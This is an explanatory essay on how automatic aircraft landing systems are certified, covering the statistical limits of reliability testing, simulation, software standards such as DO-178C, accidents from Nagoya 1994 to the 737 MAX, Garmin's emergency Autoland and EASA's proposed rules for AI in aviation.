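If a landing system breaks a limit with probability p, the chance that it completes n landings without doing so is (1 − p)ⁿ. Engineers can rule out a value of p with 95 percent confidence when that chance falls to 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives n = about 3 / p

| Landings with no failure | Failure rates ruled out |
|---|---|
| 100 | above about 3 in 100 |
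| 2,000, as in the British research by 1958 | above 1 in 670 |
| 50,000, as in Trident service by 1980 | above 1 in 17,000 |
| 3 million | above 1 in a million |
| 30 million | above 1 in 10 million |

Three million landings would take the fleet of 50 aircraft about 41 years. One failure would raise the number needed to about 4.7 million.

The problem is worse for equipment that must work throughout a flight. Butler and Finelli (1993), in *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*, considered a system allowed to fail once in a billion ten-hour flights, or about once in 10 billion hours. On average, the first failure would appear after 1.14 million years of testing one copy, or after 114 years of testing 10,000 copies at once. Even then, one failure would give only a very rough estimate of the rate.

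Littlewood and Strigini reached a similar result with Bayesian statistics, which start from an observer's prior belief and adjust it as evidence arrives. An observer with no prior opinion who has seen a system run for 1,000 hours without failing should give even odds that it will run for another 1,000 without failing. That observer would have to watch a billion hours without a failure before giving even odds of another billion. Littlewood and Strigini concluded that anyone who claims more after a short test must have started with strong beliefs, and that those beliefs need their own scientific basis.

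Much of the evidence that a landing system is safe enough comes from measuring where each aircraft touches down, not just counting failures. Suppose the touchdown points of 100 landings have a standard deviation of 230 feet. If touchdown points follow a bell curve, engineers can be about 95 percent confident that the true standard deviation is below 263 feet. That is enough to meet the one-in-a-million limit if the average touchdown point is central. Counting the same 100 landings only as successes would rule out failure rates above 3 percent. The difference, a factor of about 30,000, comes from assuming that the bell curve holds far beyond the landings anyone has measured.

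### Simulating a million landings

Engineers can replace some of that assumption with physics. The FAA says that approval of an automatic landing system typically requires a "fast-time" simulation, which runs faster than real flight and has no pilot in it. A common method is Monte Carlo simulation, which repeats a calculation many times with randomly chosen conditions:

1. The computer draws a weight, centre of gravity, flap setting, approach speed, wind, runway slope and beam error, each as often as it should occur in service.
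2. It calculates the sensor readings, applies the control laws, moves the simulated control surfaces and works out how the aircraft responds. It repeats this in small steps of time until touchdown.
3. It records the touchdown point, descent rate and bank angle, then starts again with new conditions.

The final approach from 1,000 feet takes about a minute and a half. At 100 times real speed, one computer could simulate 3 million landings in about a month, and 100 computers could do it in less than eight hours. The number of landings is no longer the main obstacle, but the result can be no more accurate than the models.

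Manufacturers therefore check the simulation against real flights. They compare how height, speed and position change over time, and how widely the touchdown points are spread. They also try to land in the strongest steady winds used in the simulation, typically a 25-knot headwind, a 15-knot crosswind and a 10-knot tailwind. If those winds don't occur during testing, the FAA accepts the simulation as long as the team has made its best effort to reach the full wind limit and has completed at least four landings at 80 percent or more of it.

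The FAA also limits how far a manufacturer can extrapolate from test landings to higher airports. Air is thinner at 8,000 feet, so an aircraft must fly about 13 percent faster to get the same lift, which changes the timing and length of the flare. After 10 to 15 successful landings at an airport 1,000 feet above sea level, a manufacturer can use a validated simulation to support approval up to 6,000 feet. Tests at 5,000 feet can support approval up to 8,000 feet, and tests at 9,000 feet can support approval up to 10,000. From 11,000 feet up, simulation cannot extend the approval.

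### The tails of the models

The rare landings that matter most lie in the tails of the distributions, where engineers have the fewest measurements. A sceptic can therefore object that the simulation starts from assumptions and so produces only more assumptions.

A small error in those assumptions can matter a lot. Suppose one landing in 1,000 happens in some unusual wind, and such landings have a standard deviation of 500 feet instead of the usual 250. The usual landings pass the far limit about three times in 10 million, but the unusual ones pass it about once in 160. That adds about six long landings per million overall, which is more than the FAA allows. Yet the standard deviation of all the landings together rises by less than half a foot, and 100 test landings have a 90 percent chance of including none of the unusual ones.

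Simulation deals better with errors that come from the aircraft's own behaviour. In the nine-second flare, an altimeter that reads 6 feet too low carries the aircraft about 1,000 feet too far, while one that reads 6 feet too high lands it only about 440 feet short. Suppose the altimeter's errors follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 2 feet, and the average touchdown is central. Under the flare law, the aircraft would land beyond the far limit about once in 2,800 landings. A designer who assumed that every 2 feet of error moved the landing by 230 feet would expect this about once in 36 million. A simulation that includes the flare law will reveal this problem, but it will reveal the effect of the unusual wind only if someone has put that wind in the model.

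Some protections do not depend on knowing how rare a condition is. A manufacturer can set a wind limit for automatic landing to keep crews out of the strongest steady winds, although a gust can still arrive after they have committed to land. For landing systems that use satellite signals corrected from the ground, the FAA requires tests with certain undetected signal faults already present. The aircraft must still stay within each of the main touchdown limits in all but one landing in 100,000, however rare the faults are. Another test simulates the largest errors that the monitors might miss.

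The objection is right that the one-in-a-million figure depends on the wind, beam and aircraft models being correct, and no practical flight-test programme can confirm them for events that rare. The objection is less damaging to the method as a whole, because engineers can change a doubtful assumption, rerun the simulated landings and see how much margin remains. Airline reports can then reveal a poor assumption if its effects are common enough.

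### Faults and programming errors

The touchdown limits cover landings with working equipment, so manufacturers analyse failures separately. A common method is a fault tree, which starts with a disaster and works back through the combinations of failures that could cause it. Engineers estimate the probability of each combination, using the channel arithmetic described earlier, and test selected failures in a simulator or in flight. The FAA does not let a manufacturer lower the estimated risk on the grounds that only a small share of landings will be automatic, because a system could then look safer just because crews seldom used it.

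This works for parts that wear out or break, because engineers can measure how often they fail. But a programming error is present from the first day and causes trouble only when certain inputs trigger it. Howard (1980), in *Progress in the use of automatic flight controls in safety critical applications*, noted that most high-authority flight control systems were still analogue but expected future ones to be mainly digital. As systems became digital, software became a larger part of the safety argument.

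Finding and fixing errors improves a program, but with diminishing returns. In an early experiment, the chance of a wrong answer fell from 98 percent per input after one repair to less than 0.1 percent after six. Butler and Finelli extended this trend to the error rate that a flight-control program running ten times a second would need. They estimated that reaching it would require 23 repairs, and that finding the last of those errors would take about 340,000 years of testing. Littlewood and Strigini saw the same pattern in a command and control system. Between its 40th and 130th failures, the total testing time rose almost twelvefold, while the average time to the next failure rose less than fourfold.

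Separately written versions of a program, such as those in the A320's computers, do not avoid the problem. In one of Butler and Finelli's examples, each version fails once in 100,000 hours, and two fail together once in 10 million hours. A century of testing would probably show no joint failures. Engineers who concluded from this that the versions were independent would underestimate the joint failure rate by a factor of more than 300. When the researchers Knight and Leveson ran 27 versions of a program on a million inputs, they did find many more coincident errors than independence predicted.

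Aviation's main software standard, DO-178C, therefore calls for developers to account for everything in the program rather than prove a failure rate. It dates from 2011 and replaced DO-178B of 1992. The standard gives no guidance on methods that predict reliability from development data because the available methods "did not provide results in which confidence can be placed", an explanation quoted in *Software Reliability and the Misuse of Statistics*.

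Zietsman (2026), in *Fifty Years of Specification Completeness*, describes its demands on software whose failure could be catastrophic. Developers must trace each requirement down to code and tests, and trace the code back up to a requirement. For a flare, the chain might look like this:

| Level | Example |
|---|---|
| System requirement | The aircraft begins to flare at 50 feet |
| High-level software requirement | The program enters flare mode when the measured height falls to 50 feet |
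| Low-level software requirement | In each cycle, compare the filtered height with 50 feet and reject invalid altimeter signals |
| Source code | The lines that make the comparison and reject the signal |

Testers would then try heights just above and below 50 feet, and an invalid signal. If they found an instruction that started the flare for some other reason, the developers would have to link it to an approved requirement or remove it, even if it had never caused a problem. Tracing in both directions helps reviewers find missing functions and ones that nobody asked for.

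It does not help much if the original requirement is wrong. Simulation and flight tests have to find errors such as the F-16's oversensitive roll control.

Critics also question how much confidence good development practice can provide. Littlewood and Strigini (2011), in *Validation of ultra-high dependability…*, recalled describing DO-178B as demanding a very low failure probability and then accepting an "insufficient method of certification" because nobody could prove that software met the demand. They admitted that some people had called this a caricature, but they still found little hard evidence of how much the recommended practices improve the chances of success. Cheap computing had made very large software tests possible, but it had also made doubts about the accuracy of the test equipment more important.

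They suggested that it is more useful to treat careful development as evidence that a program contains no dangerous errors at all, even if it cannot show how often a faulty program would fail. An assessor might be 99 percent confident that a short flare program is free of such errors and still have no good estimate of how often it would fail if it did contain one. That confidence is useful, but it does not show that the program fails less than once in a billion hours.

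### Why landing is easier to analyse than most tasks

These methods work together partly because an automatic landing is a narrow task. The aircraft follows a known path to a known place, and engineers can measure whether it got there. The FAA lists fewer than ten variables that a performance assessment must cover, including weight, wind, airport conditions and the radio beams.

A Monte Carlo simulation does not necessarily need more runs when a task has more variables, but engineers have to find out how often each value occurs and how the variables vary together. Strong winds, for example, often bring stronger turbulence. Engineers can measure much of this for a few physical quantities, but it would be far harder for a task whose conditions they could not list.

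Testing is also easier because an aircraft usually responds a little more strongly when the wind is a little stronger, so landings in an 8-knot tailwind are useful evidence about landings in a 10-knot one. Littlewood and Strigini pointed out that software often lacks this continuity, because a tiny change in input can make a program follow a completely different path. A landing computer contains software too, but most of its control laws are smooth formulas with a limited number of switches between modes. Testers can therefore concentrate on those switches, such as the change from following the glideslope to flaring.

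Johnson and Butler argued in *Design for Validation* that reliability calculations are manageable only if designers give a system few interacting components, whose failures affect one another in simple ways. For software, tracing depends on people writing down what the code should do and then writing code that does it. Zietsman notes that this does not work for neural networks, which learn their behaviour from data. Regulators are developing separate standards for such software.

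Airports remove many other uncertainties. A low-visibility runway has surveyed dimensions, maintained radio beams and protected areas around its antennas. Where the ground before the threshold is unusually difficult, the FAA calls for a special evaluation with the particular aircraft type and flight control system. The evidence applies only to landing on suitable runways.

After approval, the manufacturer must also keep the design the same or show that a change does not matter. If a new ILS receiver is equivalent to the old one, the FAA asks for at least 15 successful landings using at least two ground installations. If the manufacturer cannot show equivalence, it must run a complete flight-test programme. Tools used to develop or check software can need fresh approval too. Zietsman explains that DO-330, the related standard, requires a tool to be requalified after a change, though an impact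 analysis can limit the work.

Engineers who make small changes to a system can keep much of the earlier evidence, but past success does not transfer easily to a new kind of system. Littlewood and Strigini imagined a development method whose every product had met its safety target. After ten successes in a row, an observer with no prior opinion should still put the chance that the next product falls short at about 8 percent. Even this estimate assumes that the next product is similar to the others. They found no convincing way to measure whether building an automatic landing system was similar enough to building a fly-by-wire system for experience with one to count towards the other.

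## 1994 to 2019: accidents that exposed gaps in the limits on authority

Engineers built automatic landing systems with spare channels, analyzed them with fault trees, and simulated a million landings or more. They held some related functions, such as automatic trim and throttles, to a lower standard because they expected a pilot to correct any faults. In several accidents between 1994 and 2019, the pilots could not correct the faults or did not do so in time.

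### Nagoya, 1994: an override that made things worse

On 26 April 1994 a China Airlines Airbus A300-600R was approaching Nagoya, Japan, with the first officer flying by hand. At about 1,070 feet the first officer accidentally triggered the go-around lever on the throttles. The engines sped up and the aircraft levelled off. The captain noticed and told the first officer to disengage, but switching off the automatic throttle did not cancel the go-around command. The US accident investigation board, NTSB (1994), worked out the rest from the flight recorders:

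1. Nine seconds after the aircraft levelled off, the crew engaged both autopilots, which began flying a go-around.
2. The first officer pushed the control column forward to get back down to the glideslope.
3. The autopilot trimmed the other way. In 18 seconds it tilted the horizontal stabilizer from 5.3 degrees nose-up to its limit of 12.8.
4. The autopilot stayed engaged for another 12 seconds. When engine thrust then increased, it pushed the nose up further, and full nose-down elevator could not hold it.
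5. The nose rose to 52 degrees, the speed fell to 78 knots and the aircraft stalled. Of the 271 people on board, 264 died.

Part of the extra thrust came from a stall protection system, which increased engine power when the wing's angle to the air became too steep. With the stabilizer so far out of trim, the added thrust made recovery harder.

The crew of the Beech Queen Air described earlier had the same problem when they pulled against an autopilot that controlled the trim. On the A300, a push of about 33 pounds would have disconnected the autopilot above 1,500 feet, but no amount of force would have disconnected it below that height in landing or go-around mode. The pilots could still have switched it off, but they apparently did not realize that it was trimming against them. The traditional hardover tests would not have revealed this danger, because they began with a failed component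 and the A300's engines, flight controls and structure worked normally.

Airbus already had a remedy. In February 1991 the crew of an A310 approaching Moscow had pushed against the autopilot in the same way, and the aircraft pitched up steeply three times before they regained control. In June 1993 Airbus offered a software change that let a 33-pound push disconnect the autopilot above 400 feet. According to *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report 96-5* (1996), by Japan's Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission, Airbus did not classify the change as mandatory, and China Airlines had not made it by the time of the accident ten months later. The airline then modified its aircraft in less than five months.

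The NTSB thought the accident would probably not have happened if pushing the column had disconnected the autopilot. It noted that Boeing and Douglas aircraft had such protections at every height, including switches that stopped the electric trim when a pilot moved the column against it. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission also wanted better training, but it doubted that routine training could prepare crews for every rare combination of modes, and it asked for designs that allowed for how people think under stress.

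### The override rule of 2006

In 1957, US airliner rules dropped the requirement that pilots be able to overpower the autopilot. The Federal Register's *Safety Standards for Flight Guidance Systems* (2006) sets out the FAA's replacement for the old autopilot rule. The new rule covered the autopilot and flight director together with the automatic throttle, which the old rule had not covered.

The current rule, eCFR's *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system*, prohibits an autopilot from creating a potential hazard when the crew applies force to the controls, and an automatic throttle from creating one when a pilot moves the thrust levers. The system must also have a means of keeping the aircraft from straying too far outside its normal speed range. These requirements are broader than the old one, because an override must now be safe as well as physically possible.

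The new rule came 12 years after Nagoya and applied only to new designs and some changes to existing ones. The FAA estimated that it would be worth its cost if it prevented seven accidents in 34 years. Thousands of airliners approved under older rules stayed in service, including the Boeing 737-800.

### Amsterdam, 2009: one altimeter and an automatic throttle

On 25 February 2009, a Turkish Airlines 737-800 was approaching Amsterdam when its left radio altimeter began to read −8 feet. The automatic throttle used that altimeter unless the altimeter system flagged a fault, which it did not. The automatic throttle therefore responded as if the aircraft were about to touch down and closed the throttles for the flare.

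The right autopilot was using the other altimeter, which was accurate, and kept the aircraft on the glideslope by raising the nose as the speed fell. Each system responded correctly to the height it received, but together they were flying the aircraft towards a stall. Idle thrust did not seem strange at first because the aircraft had joined the glideslope from above and needed to slow down anyway.

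The Dutch Safety Board's *Crashed during approach, Boeing 737-800, near Amsterdam Schiphol airport, 25 February 2009* (2010) found that the speed dropped below the selected 144 knots at 750 feet. The crew were still doing the landing checklist and did not notice until the stall warning came 24 seconds later, at 460 feet. The first officer pushed the throttles forward. The captain then took control, which probably interrupted that movement, and the automatic throttle pulled the levers back to idle. Nine seconds passed between the warning and full thrust. By then the aircraft had stalled at 450 feet or lower, too low for a recovery that would have taken 500 to 800 feet. Nine of the 135 people on board died.

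Like the Trident, the 737 relied on a pilot to control the speed if the automatic throttle failed. Its second altimeter served as a backup only when the first detected its own fault.

In 2004 Boeing's safety review board had discussed two earlier cases of this failure, in which a false reading closed the throttles at 2,100 and 1,200 feet. After statistical analysis and simulator tests, Boeing concluded that the failure was not a safety problem. It thought a false reading below 500 feet was very unlikely, and expected pilots to have enough warning to recover. The Dutch Safety Board thought Boeing should at least have told pilots about the failure.

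Poor reporting made the problem look smaller than it was. Boeing estimated that its fleet had 456 wrong readings without a fault warning in 2008, about one every 17,500 flight hours. The crashed aircraft's data contained 148 wrong readings in 1,143 flights, or about one every 23 hours. One aircraft is not a representative sample, and most of these readings had little effect, but other airlines' data also showed many more errors than their pilots had reported. Turkish Airlines' safety department received 550 reports from its crews in 2008, and none concerned the altimeters.

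The usual calculation also made the risk look smaller by averaging such events over all flight time, although the false reading could close the throttles only during an approach. If the vulnerable part of a three-hour flight lasts six minutes, the failure rate during those minutes is 30 times the average for the flight. The FAA already used the period of exposure in its calculations for automatic landing, and the Dutch Safety Board suggested doing the same for this failure.

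From 2006, Boeing fitted new 737s with software that compared the readings of the two altimeters and blocked the flare command if they differed by more than 20 feet. About 1,200 older aircraft, including the one that crashed, could not use this software because they had a different make of automatic throttle. Tests after the accident showed that the software did not always prevent the throttles from closing too early.

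### Munich, 2011: a good receiver and a bent beam

On 3 November 2011 a Boeing 777 arriving at Munich from Manchester made an automatic landing in visibility of 2 kilometres. The aircraft was equipped to land in thick fog, and its three localizer receivers were working. As the 777 crossed the runway threshold, a regional jet taking off ahead of it passed in front of the localizer antenna and distorted the beam.

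All three receivers picked up the same distorted signal, so comparing them revealed no fault, according to the BFU, the German investigation bureau. The 777 banked left and touched down on its left main wheels. The captain apparently pressed the go-around button at that moment, but the go-around mode had just switched off, as designed, because a main wheel was on the ground.

The autopilot then steered along the false centreline. The captain began pressing the right rudder pedal about two seconds after touchdown, but this had no effect while the autopilot was engaged. The co-pilot began pressing too five seconds after the captain, as the aircraft left the runway at about 120 knots. The autopilot disengaged about three seconds later. The aircraft turned back, crossed the runway and stopped in the grass on the other side. Nobody was hurt.

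The controller would have kept the regional jet on the ground until the 777 had landed if there had been fog, but visibility was 2 kilometres, so that precaution did not apply. The crew had not told the controller that they planned an automatic landing. Their airline recommended automatic landings in such weather, but it also warned pilots that the beam might be disturbed and told them to guard the controls.

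Airports do not protect the beam in clear weather the way they do in fog, which complicates the argument that landings in clear weather are good evidence about landings in fog. A practice landing in clear weather can therefore be harder for the autopilot than a real landing in fog, and only the pilot's ability to see outside makes up for this.

The BFU thought crews everywhere should tell controllers about automatic landings when the fog precautions are not in force, but this may not be enough. ATSB's *767 freighter descended below glideslope after signal interference from taxiing aircraft* (2026) describes a practice automatic landing at Sydney in September 2025. The crew told air traffic control and wrongly assumed that controllers would protect the beam. Two Airbus A380s taxied through the critical area, and the autopilot took the aircraft about 1,000 feet below the glideslope before the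 crew levelled off. Boeing plans a software change for the 767 in 2027 to deal with this kind of error.

### The 737 MAX: small steps towards a large authority

The Boeing 737 MAX entered service in 2017 with larger engines than earlier 737s and a new software function, the Maneuvering Characteristics Augmentation System (MCAS). MCAS worked while the pilot was flying by hand with the flaps up, and was not part of the autopilot. When the angle of attack (the angle at which the wing meets the air) became too high, MCAS tilted the stabilizer to push the nose down.

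Boeing first designed MCAS for tight turns at high speed, where it could move the stabilizer by up to 0.6 degrees. Flight tests then showed that the aircraft also needed help when flying slowly. The stabilizer has less effect at low speed, so Boeing raised the limit to 2.5 degrees, about four times the original. Boeing also removed the requirement that the load factor be high before MCAS could act, because a slow aircraft near the stall may be flying at about 1 g.

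The new limit applied to each activation, not to the total. MCAS moved the stabilizer at about 0.27 degrees per second, so a full activation took about nine seconds. If the pilot trimmed back with the electric switches, the software reset and could act again five seconds after the pilot stopped. If a pilot took out only 1 degree each time, every round would leave the stabilizer 1.5 degrees further nose-down, for a total of 4.5 degrees after three rounds. By contrast, a yaw damper limited to 5 degrees of rudder stays within 5 degrees however often it acts.

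The 737 has an angle-of-attack sensor on each side of its nose, but MCAS used only one of them on any flight. Boeing had classed an unwanted activation in normal flight as less than catastrophic, and the rules allow a single failure to cause an effect of that severity. The classification relied on Boeing's assumption that pilots would respond in about four seconds, in which time MCAS would move the stabilizer 1.1 degrees. If a pilot took ten seconds, MCAS would move it the full 2.5 degrees, whereas the original limit would have stopped it at 0.6. A congressional investigation later found that a Boeing test pilot had taken more than ten seconds to respond in a simulator in 2012.

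MCAS also bypassed a protection that the NTSB had listed after Nagoya. On earlier 737s, pulling the column back stopped the electric trim from moving the stabilizer nose-down. Boeing disabled this protection while MCAS was acting, because a pilot in a tight turn would already be pulling back, which would have blocked MCAS.

On 29 October 2018 a faulty sensor reading triggered MCAS more than 20 times on a Lion Air flight from Jakarta before the aircraft hit the sea. The day before, another crew had met the same fault in the same aircraft, switched off the electric trim and landed safely. After the crash, the FAA ordered airlines to add instructions for switching off the electric trim to the flight manual. On 10 March 2019 an Ethiopian Airlines crew facing a similar fault switched off the trim, but they could not turn the manual trim wheel at high speed. They switched the electric trim back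 on, and MCAS pushed the nose down again. The two crashes killed 346 people.

### What Boeing and the FAA reassessed

The Joint Authorities Technical Review, an international team of regulators and NASA staff, examined the approval in *Boeing 737 MAX Flight Control System* (2019). The team's chair said MCAS had grown from "relatively benign" to "much more aggressive". Boeing had not consistently updated its safety assessments to match, or properly reviewed its assumptions about the design. It also had not identified how the changes might add to the crew's workload.

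The FAA was badly placed to notice this because it had delegated much of the approval work to Boeing employees acting on its behalf and knew too little about MCAS to judge it independently. During certification, Boeing also removed the description of MCAS from the draft pilot manual, so the FAA board that assessed training did not fully understand the function.

The FAA had approved the MAX as a change to a type first certified in 1967. Under that procedure, a manufacturer reassesses the changed parts and whatever they affect, but not the whole aircraft. The Joint Authorities Technical Review found that Boeing and the FAA had followed the procedure. It also found that the procedure worked for separate changes but did not adequately address their cumulative effect or how pilots would cope. The 2006 override rule probably did not help either, because it covered autopilots, automatic throttles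 and flight directors, and MCAS was none of these.

The FAA's own review (2021) listed the single sensor and the repeated commands first among the safety issues. Boeing's revised software compares the two sensors and disables MCAS if they disagree too much. MCAS now acts only once each time the angle of attack becomes too high, and a pilot can always counter it with the column alone. These changes restored the kind of limits that designers gave yaw dampers in the 1950s.

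Congress changed the approval process in December 2020. Manufacturers must now tell the FAA about any system that can alter an airliner's flight path or speed without a command from the crew, and how it can fail. The FAA must check the assumptions about human behaviour behind a critical design feature before it delegates the feature's approval. In 2024 the FAA began requiring aircraft manufacturers to run formal safety management systems, which the review had suggested as one way to make safety assessment more independent of design.

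### Whether the method corrects itself

Supporters of the stepwise method can point out that investigators found the technical cause of each crash, and that manufacturers and regulators then changed the designs or the rules. The overall record is also very good, with an average of one fatal airliner crash worldwide for every 2.5 to 3 million flights in the five years before the review. A selection of four accidents also leaves out the many small changes that caused no harm.

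But in most of these cases the warning came well before the accident. Airbus had a fix for the Nagoya problem, Boeing had discussed the Amsterdam failure almost five years earlier, and the second MAX crash came more than four months after the first. Existing knowledge was enough to prevent these accidents, but the people assessing the risk had judged it low enough to leave to the crew.

These accidents support the view that small extensions of authority can escape the scrutiny that large ones receive. Automatic landing in fog obviously removed the pilot as a backup, so regulators demanded proof that the equipment could work safely without one. In theory, the pilot was still the backup for the A300's trim, the 737's automatic throttle and MCAS, which made a fault seem less severe and justified simpler protection. Nobody had adequately tested whether an ordinary crew could recognize the fault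 and recover in time.

Scrutinizing every software change as closely as a new landing system would be impractical and might delay useful fixes, such as the one Airbus offered in 1993. The Joint Authorities Technical Review recommended matching the depth of the assessment to a change's effect on the whole aircraft. For MCAS, that would have meant redoing the assessment when the limit rose from 0.6 to 2.5 degrees, even though the software change was small.

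## 2019 to 2026: emergency landing systems and machine learning in aircraft

Boeing had counted on pilots to correct an MCAS fault within about four seconds. Garmin, the American avionics maker, by contrast designed its emergency Autoland for when nobody on board can fly. The system is for private and business aircraft, many of which carry only one pilot.

### How emergency Autoland works

A pilot or passenger can start the system with a button on the instrument panel. It also starts by itself if the pilot has done nothing for some time. Aerospace America lists two more triggers: an aircraft that is not recovering from a manoeuvre, and a cabin pressure fault that the pilot has not dealt with. After that the sequence is as follows:

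1. The system chooses an airport and plots a route that allows for terrain and bad weather. It favours airports with a control tower, according to AVweb's *Garmin’s Autoland*.
2. A synthetic voice announces the emergency, the runway and the minutes to landing, both on the international emergency frequency and on the airport's own.
3. Videos on the cockpit screen tell passengers what is happening, how to prepare for landing and how to open the door.
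4. Near the airport the system lowers the flaps and landing gear. It lands, brakes to a stop and shuts down the engines.

The system needs a working aircraft. If the engine fails, according to AVweb, the autopilot can only keep the aircraft above stall speed as it descends, and the aircraft will probably land outside an airport with its wheels up. The aircraft could also collide with other traffic, and a pilot slumped over the controls may interfere with the system.

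Garmin introduced Autoland in 2019. The FAA certified it in May 2020 on the Piper M600, a single-engined turboprop, and on two other types later that year. *Emergency Autoland*, from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA), describes a full test on one of those two, the Daher TBM 940. French air traffic controllers took part, and the aircraft landed, stopped and shut down without help from the pilot. Walsh (2026) reports in *Garmin Autoland Tops 2,500 Aircraft* that by October 2026 more than 2,500 aircraft of over 15 models had the system, nearly 250 of them as a retrofit. Daleo (2026), in *More Than 2,500 Aircraft Now Equipped With Garmin Autoland*, counts only one recorded activation in a real emergency.

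### Colorado, 20 December 2025

That activation happened in a Beechcraft King Air B200, a twin-engined turboprop flying from Aspen with two pilots and no passengers. AIN's *King Air B200 Lands Safely after Garmin Emergency Autoland Activation* (2025) quotes a statement from the operator, Buffalo River Aviation, that the aircraft suddenly lost cabin pressure as it climbed through 23,000 feet. The pilots put on their oxygen masks, and Garmin's emergency descent mode and Autoland engaged automatically. Autoland flew the aircraft to Rocky Mountain Metropolitan Airport, near Denver, and landed it.

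Both pilots were conscious and able to fly. By the operator's account, they chose to leave the system on and monitor it, ready to take over if it malfunctioned. They were in cloud and icing conditions over mountains and did not know why the cabin had lost pressure. The operator also cited the "binary (all-or-nothing) function" of the emergency systems. A pilot can switch Autoland off, according to King Air Magazine's *Garmin Autoland Achieves First Confirmed In-service Activation*, so the crew could have taken back control.

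People outside the aircraft heard the synthetic voice wrongly announce "pilot incapacitation". A pilot nearby also heard somebody, apparently in an oxygen mask, report a loss of pressure and then go silent. The tower controller treated the King Air as an aircraft without a radio, cleared it to land on any runway and held other traffic. The wrong announcement seems to have done no harm, since a controller would clear the way for either kind of emergency.

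The account of what the pilots decided comes from their operator, which has an obvious interest in showing that they acted well. FlightGlobal reports that the FAA was investigating but would say little more than that the pilot had lost contact with controllers. AVBrief's *Autoland Saves King Air, Everyone Safe, FAA, NTSB Launch Probes* reports that neither man needed treatment when the aircraft arrived, which fits the operator's account.

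### Safer than no pilot

Regulators would not let an airline land passengers in fog with a system that had been used so little in service. By the calculation applied earlier to landing records, one success in one attempt rules out only failure rates above 95 percent. Most of the evidence for emergency Autoland came from testing, and the system had to meet an easier standard than one used for airline landings in fog.

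Phil Straub, who heads Garmin's aviation division, told The Air Current that the loss of the pilot is a "post-catastrophic" event, after which the chance of a good outcome is "really quite low". Garmin could therefore certify the system to a lower reliability standard than an airliner's Category III equipment, which made the system cheap enough for small aircraft.

Suppose a lone pilot has a 1 percent chance of collapsing at some point in a year. That is about one in a million for each hour. If Autoland then fails once in 1,000 attempts:

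chance of both per flight hour = (1 / 1,000,000) × (1 / 1,000) = one in a billion

So a fairly unreliable system used only in the rare emergency it is meant for could bring this risk down to the level the FAA requires for an airliner's worst failures. Even a system that failed one time in ten would save most of the people on board. But if healthy crews used the same system for every landing, with nobody ready to take over, a failure rate of one in 1,000 would mean one failed landing in every 1,000 flights.

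The first Piper M600s with Autoland show the different standards for emergency and ordinary use. AOPA reported that their automatic throttle worked only during an emergency landing because Piper had not yet finished certifying it for ordinary flight. Garmin told Aerospace America in 2020 that routine automatic landing would be much harder to certify.

The comparison with an unpiloted aircraft is fair, although passengers have occasionally landed aircraft without Autoland. In April 2009 a passenger in Florida landed a King Air with the help of several controllers after the pilot's heart failed, according to the NTSB's *Aviation Investigation Final Report*. AIN's *NTSB* (2026) reports a similar landing in 2024. Two rescues are not enough to establish how often such landings succeed, and few people would choose to rely on one.

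The comparison did not apply to the Colorado crew, who were healthy but used equipment approved for an incapacitated crew. The Air Current says this was not quite what Garmin and the FAA had in mind. The crew's decision may well have been sensible, since they were watching the system and could switch it off. But the decision extended the system's authority in practice, without new approval, because two pilots trusted the system more than the alternatives. Straub said that Garmin was learning from the event, and the company is revisiting some of its assumptions.

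### Fewer pilots in an airliner

An airline that wants to fly with fewer pilots has to show that doing so is as safe as flying with two healthy pilots. EASA commissioned a study of extended minimum-crew operations, in which one pilot flies the cruise alone while the other rests. Airlines would save money on long flights that now carry three or four pilots.

Pilot incapacitation is again a central problem, and one volume of the study, Simons's *Report on pilot incapacitation management*, is devoted to it. The aircraft first has to detect that the pilot is no longer fit to fly, and then stay safe until the other pilot has woken up, reached the cockpit and understood the situation. Drowsiness may be harder to detect than collapse. The resting pilot also can't catch the flying pilot's mistakes. Even a full crew can miss mistakes, as the crew of the Korean Air Lines 747 did in 1983.

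The study concluded in 2025 that, with present cockpits, nobody could adequately show such flights to be as safe as flights with two pilots at the controls. EASA turned instead to cockpit technology that might first make two-pilot flying safer. Emergency Autoland does not answer the objection, because an airline operating such flights would create the situation that Garmin's system is meant to rescue people from.

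### Why learned software does not fit DO-178C

Designers can write down most of what an emergency landing system has to do, but nobody can write a complete set of rules for recognizing a runway in a camera image, including in haze, snow or low sun. Engineers can instead train a neural network to recognize runways. The network consists of layers of nodes. Each node multiplies the numbers it receives by adjustable weights, adds them up and passes on the result. Training repeatedly changes the weights to reduce the network's errors on a large set of examples.

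DO-178C calls for developers to trace code to requirements. They can do this for the few lines that multiply and add in a neural network, but those lines are the same whether the network recognizes runways or birds. What the network does depends on its weights. A small network may have 20,000 weights, and a reviewer can't name the requirement that any one of them serves. Coverage tests, which check that the tests have run every part of the code, also lose most of their value, because a single image runs nearly all of it.

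EASA (2026) makes the same point in a paper for Asian and Pacific regulators, writing that a model's behaviour "cannot be separated from the data and learning process". Zietsman adds that a network may give different answers to the same input. That is true of language models that generate words partly at random, but a network with fixed weights can give the same answer every time. Such a network is still hard to certify because its answer may be wrong for an input that nobody tested.

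Learned software is easier to certify for less critical uses. Christensen, Stefani and colleagues (2026), in *On the Applicability of Safety Nets*, cite work that fitted learned software, such as a program that reads runway signs, into existing methods up to level C, the middle of DO-178C's five levels. They conclude that ordinary verification is not enough above that level.

### EASA's proposals and ED-324

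EASA published its first proposed rules for AI, NPA 2025-07, on 10 November 2025. They set general standards for assurance, human factors and ethics, partly to meet the EU's AI Act. EASA sorts AI systems by how much they leave to people. The table's split of Level 3 follows *Navigating the Runway*, Halldale's article on the proposal.

| Level | What the AI does | The human's part |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Gathers and analyses information, with no link to decisions | No direct contact with it |
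| 1 | Helps a person to gather information, analyse it or decide | Decides |
| 2 | Decides or acts automatically | Oversees it |
| 3A | Decides and acts | Can override it |
| 3B | Decides and acts | Cannot override it |

The proposal covers Levels 1 and 2, so an emergency landing system based on AI would fall outside it. EASA told Halldale that it would at first limit how critical an AI system's function could be. It would also bar safety-related systems from continuing to learn in service. Developers could retrain a network on the ground and introduce the new version as a documented change, much as they do with other software. They would have to define the conditions in which the network would operate, show that their data represent those conditions, and monitor its performance after approval.

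The ban on learning in service is very important for test evidence, because if the weights changed after every flight, the test results would apply to a network that no longer existed.

The European Cockpit Association, which represents pilots, told Halldale that AI should have no operational authority, "even limited", in safety-critical work, and that people must remain the only decision-makers. Level 2 is less strict, since it allows automatic decisions under human oversight. The association also objects to any system whose reasoning nobody can follow. On this it is closer to EASA, which wants explanations suited to the people who rely on them.

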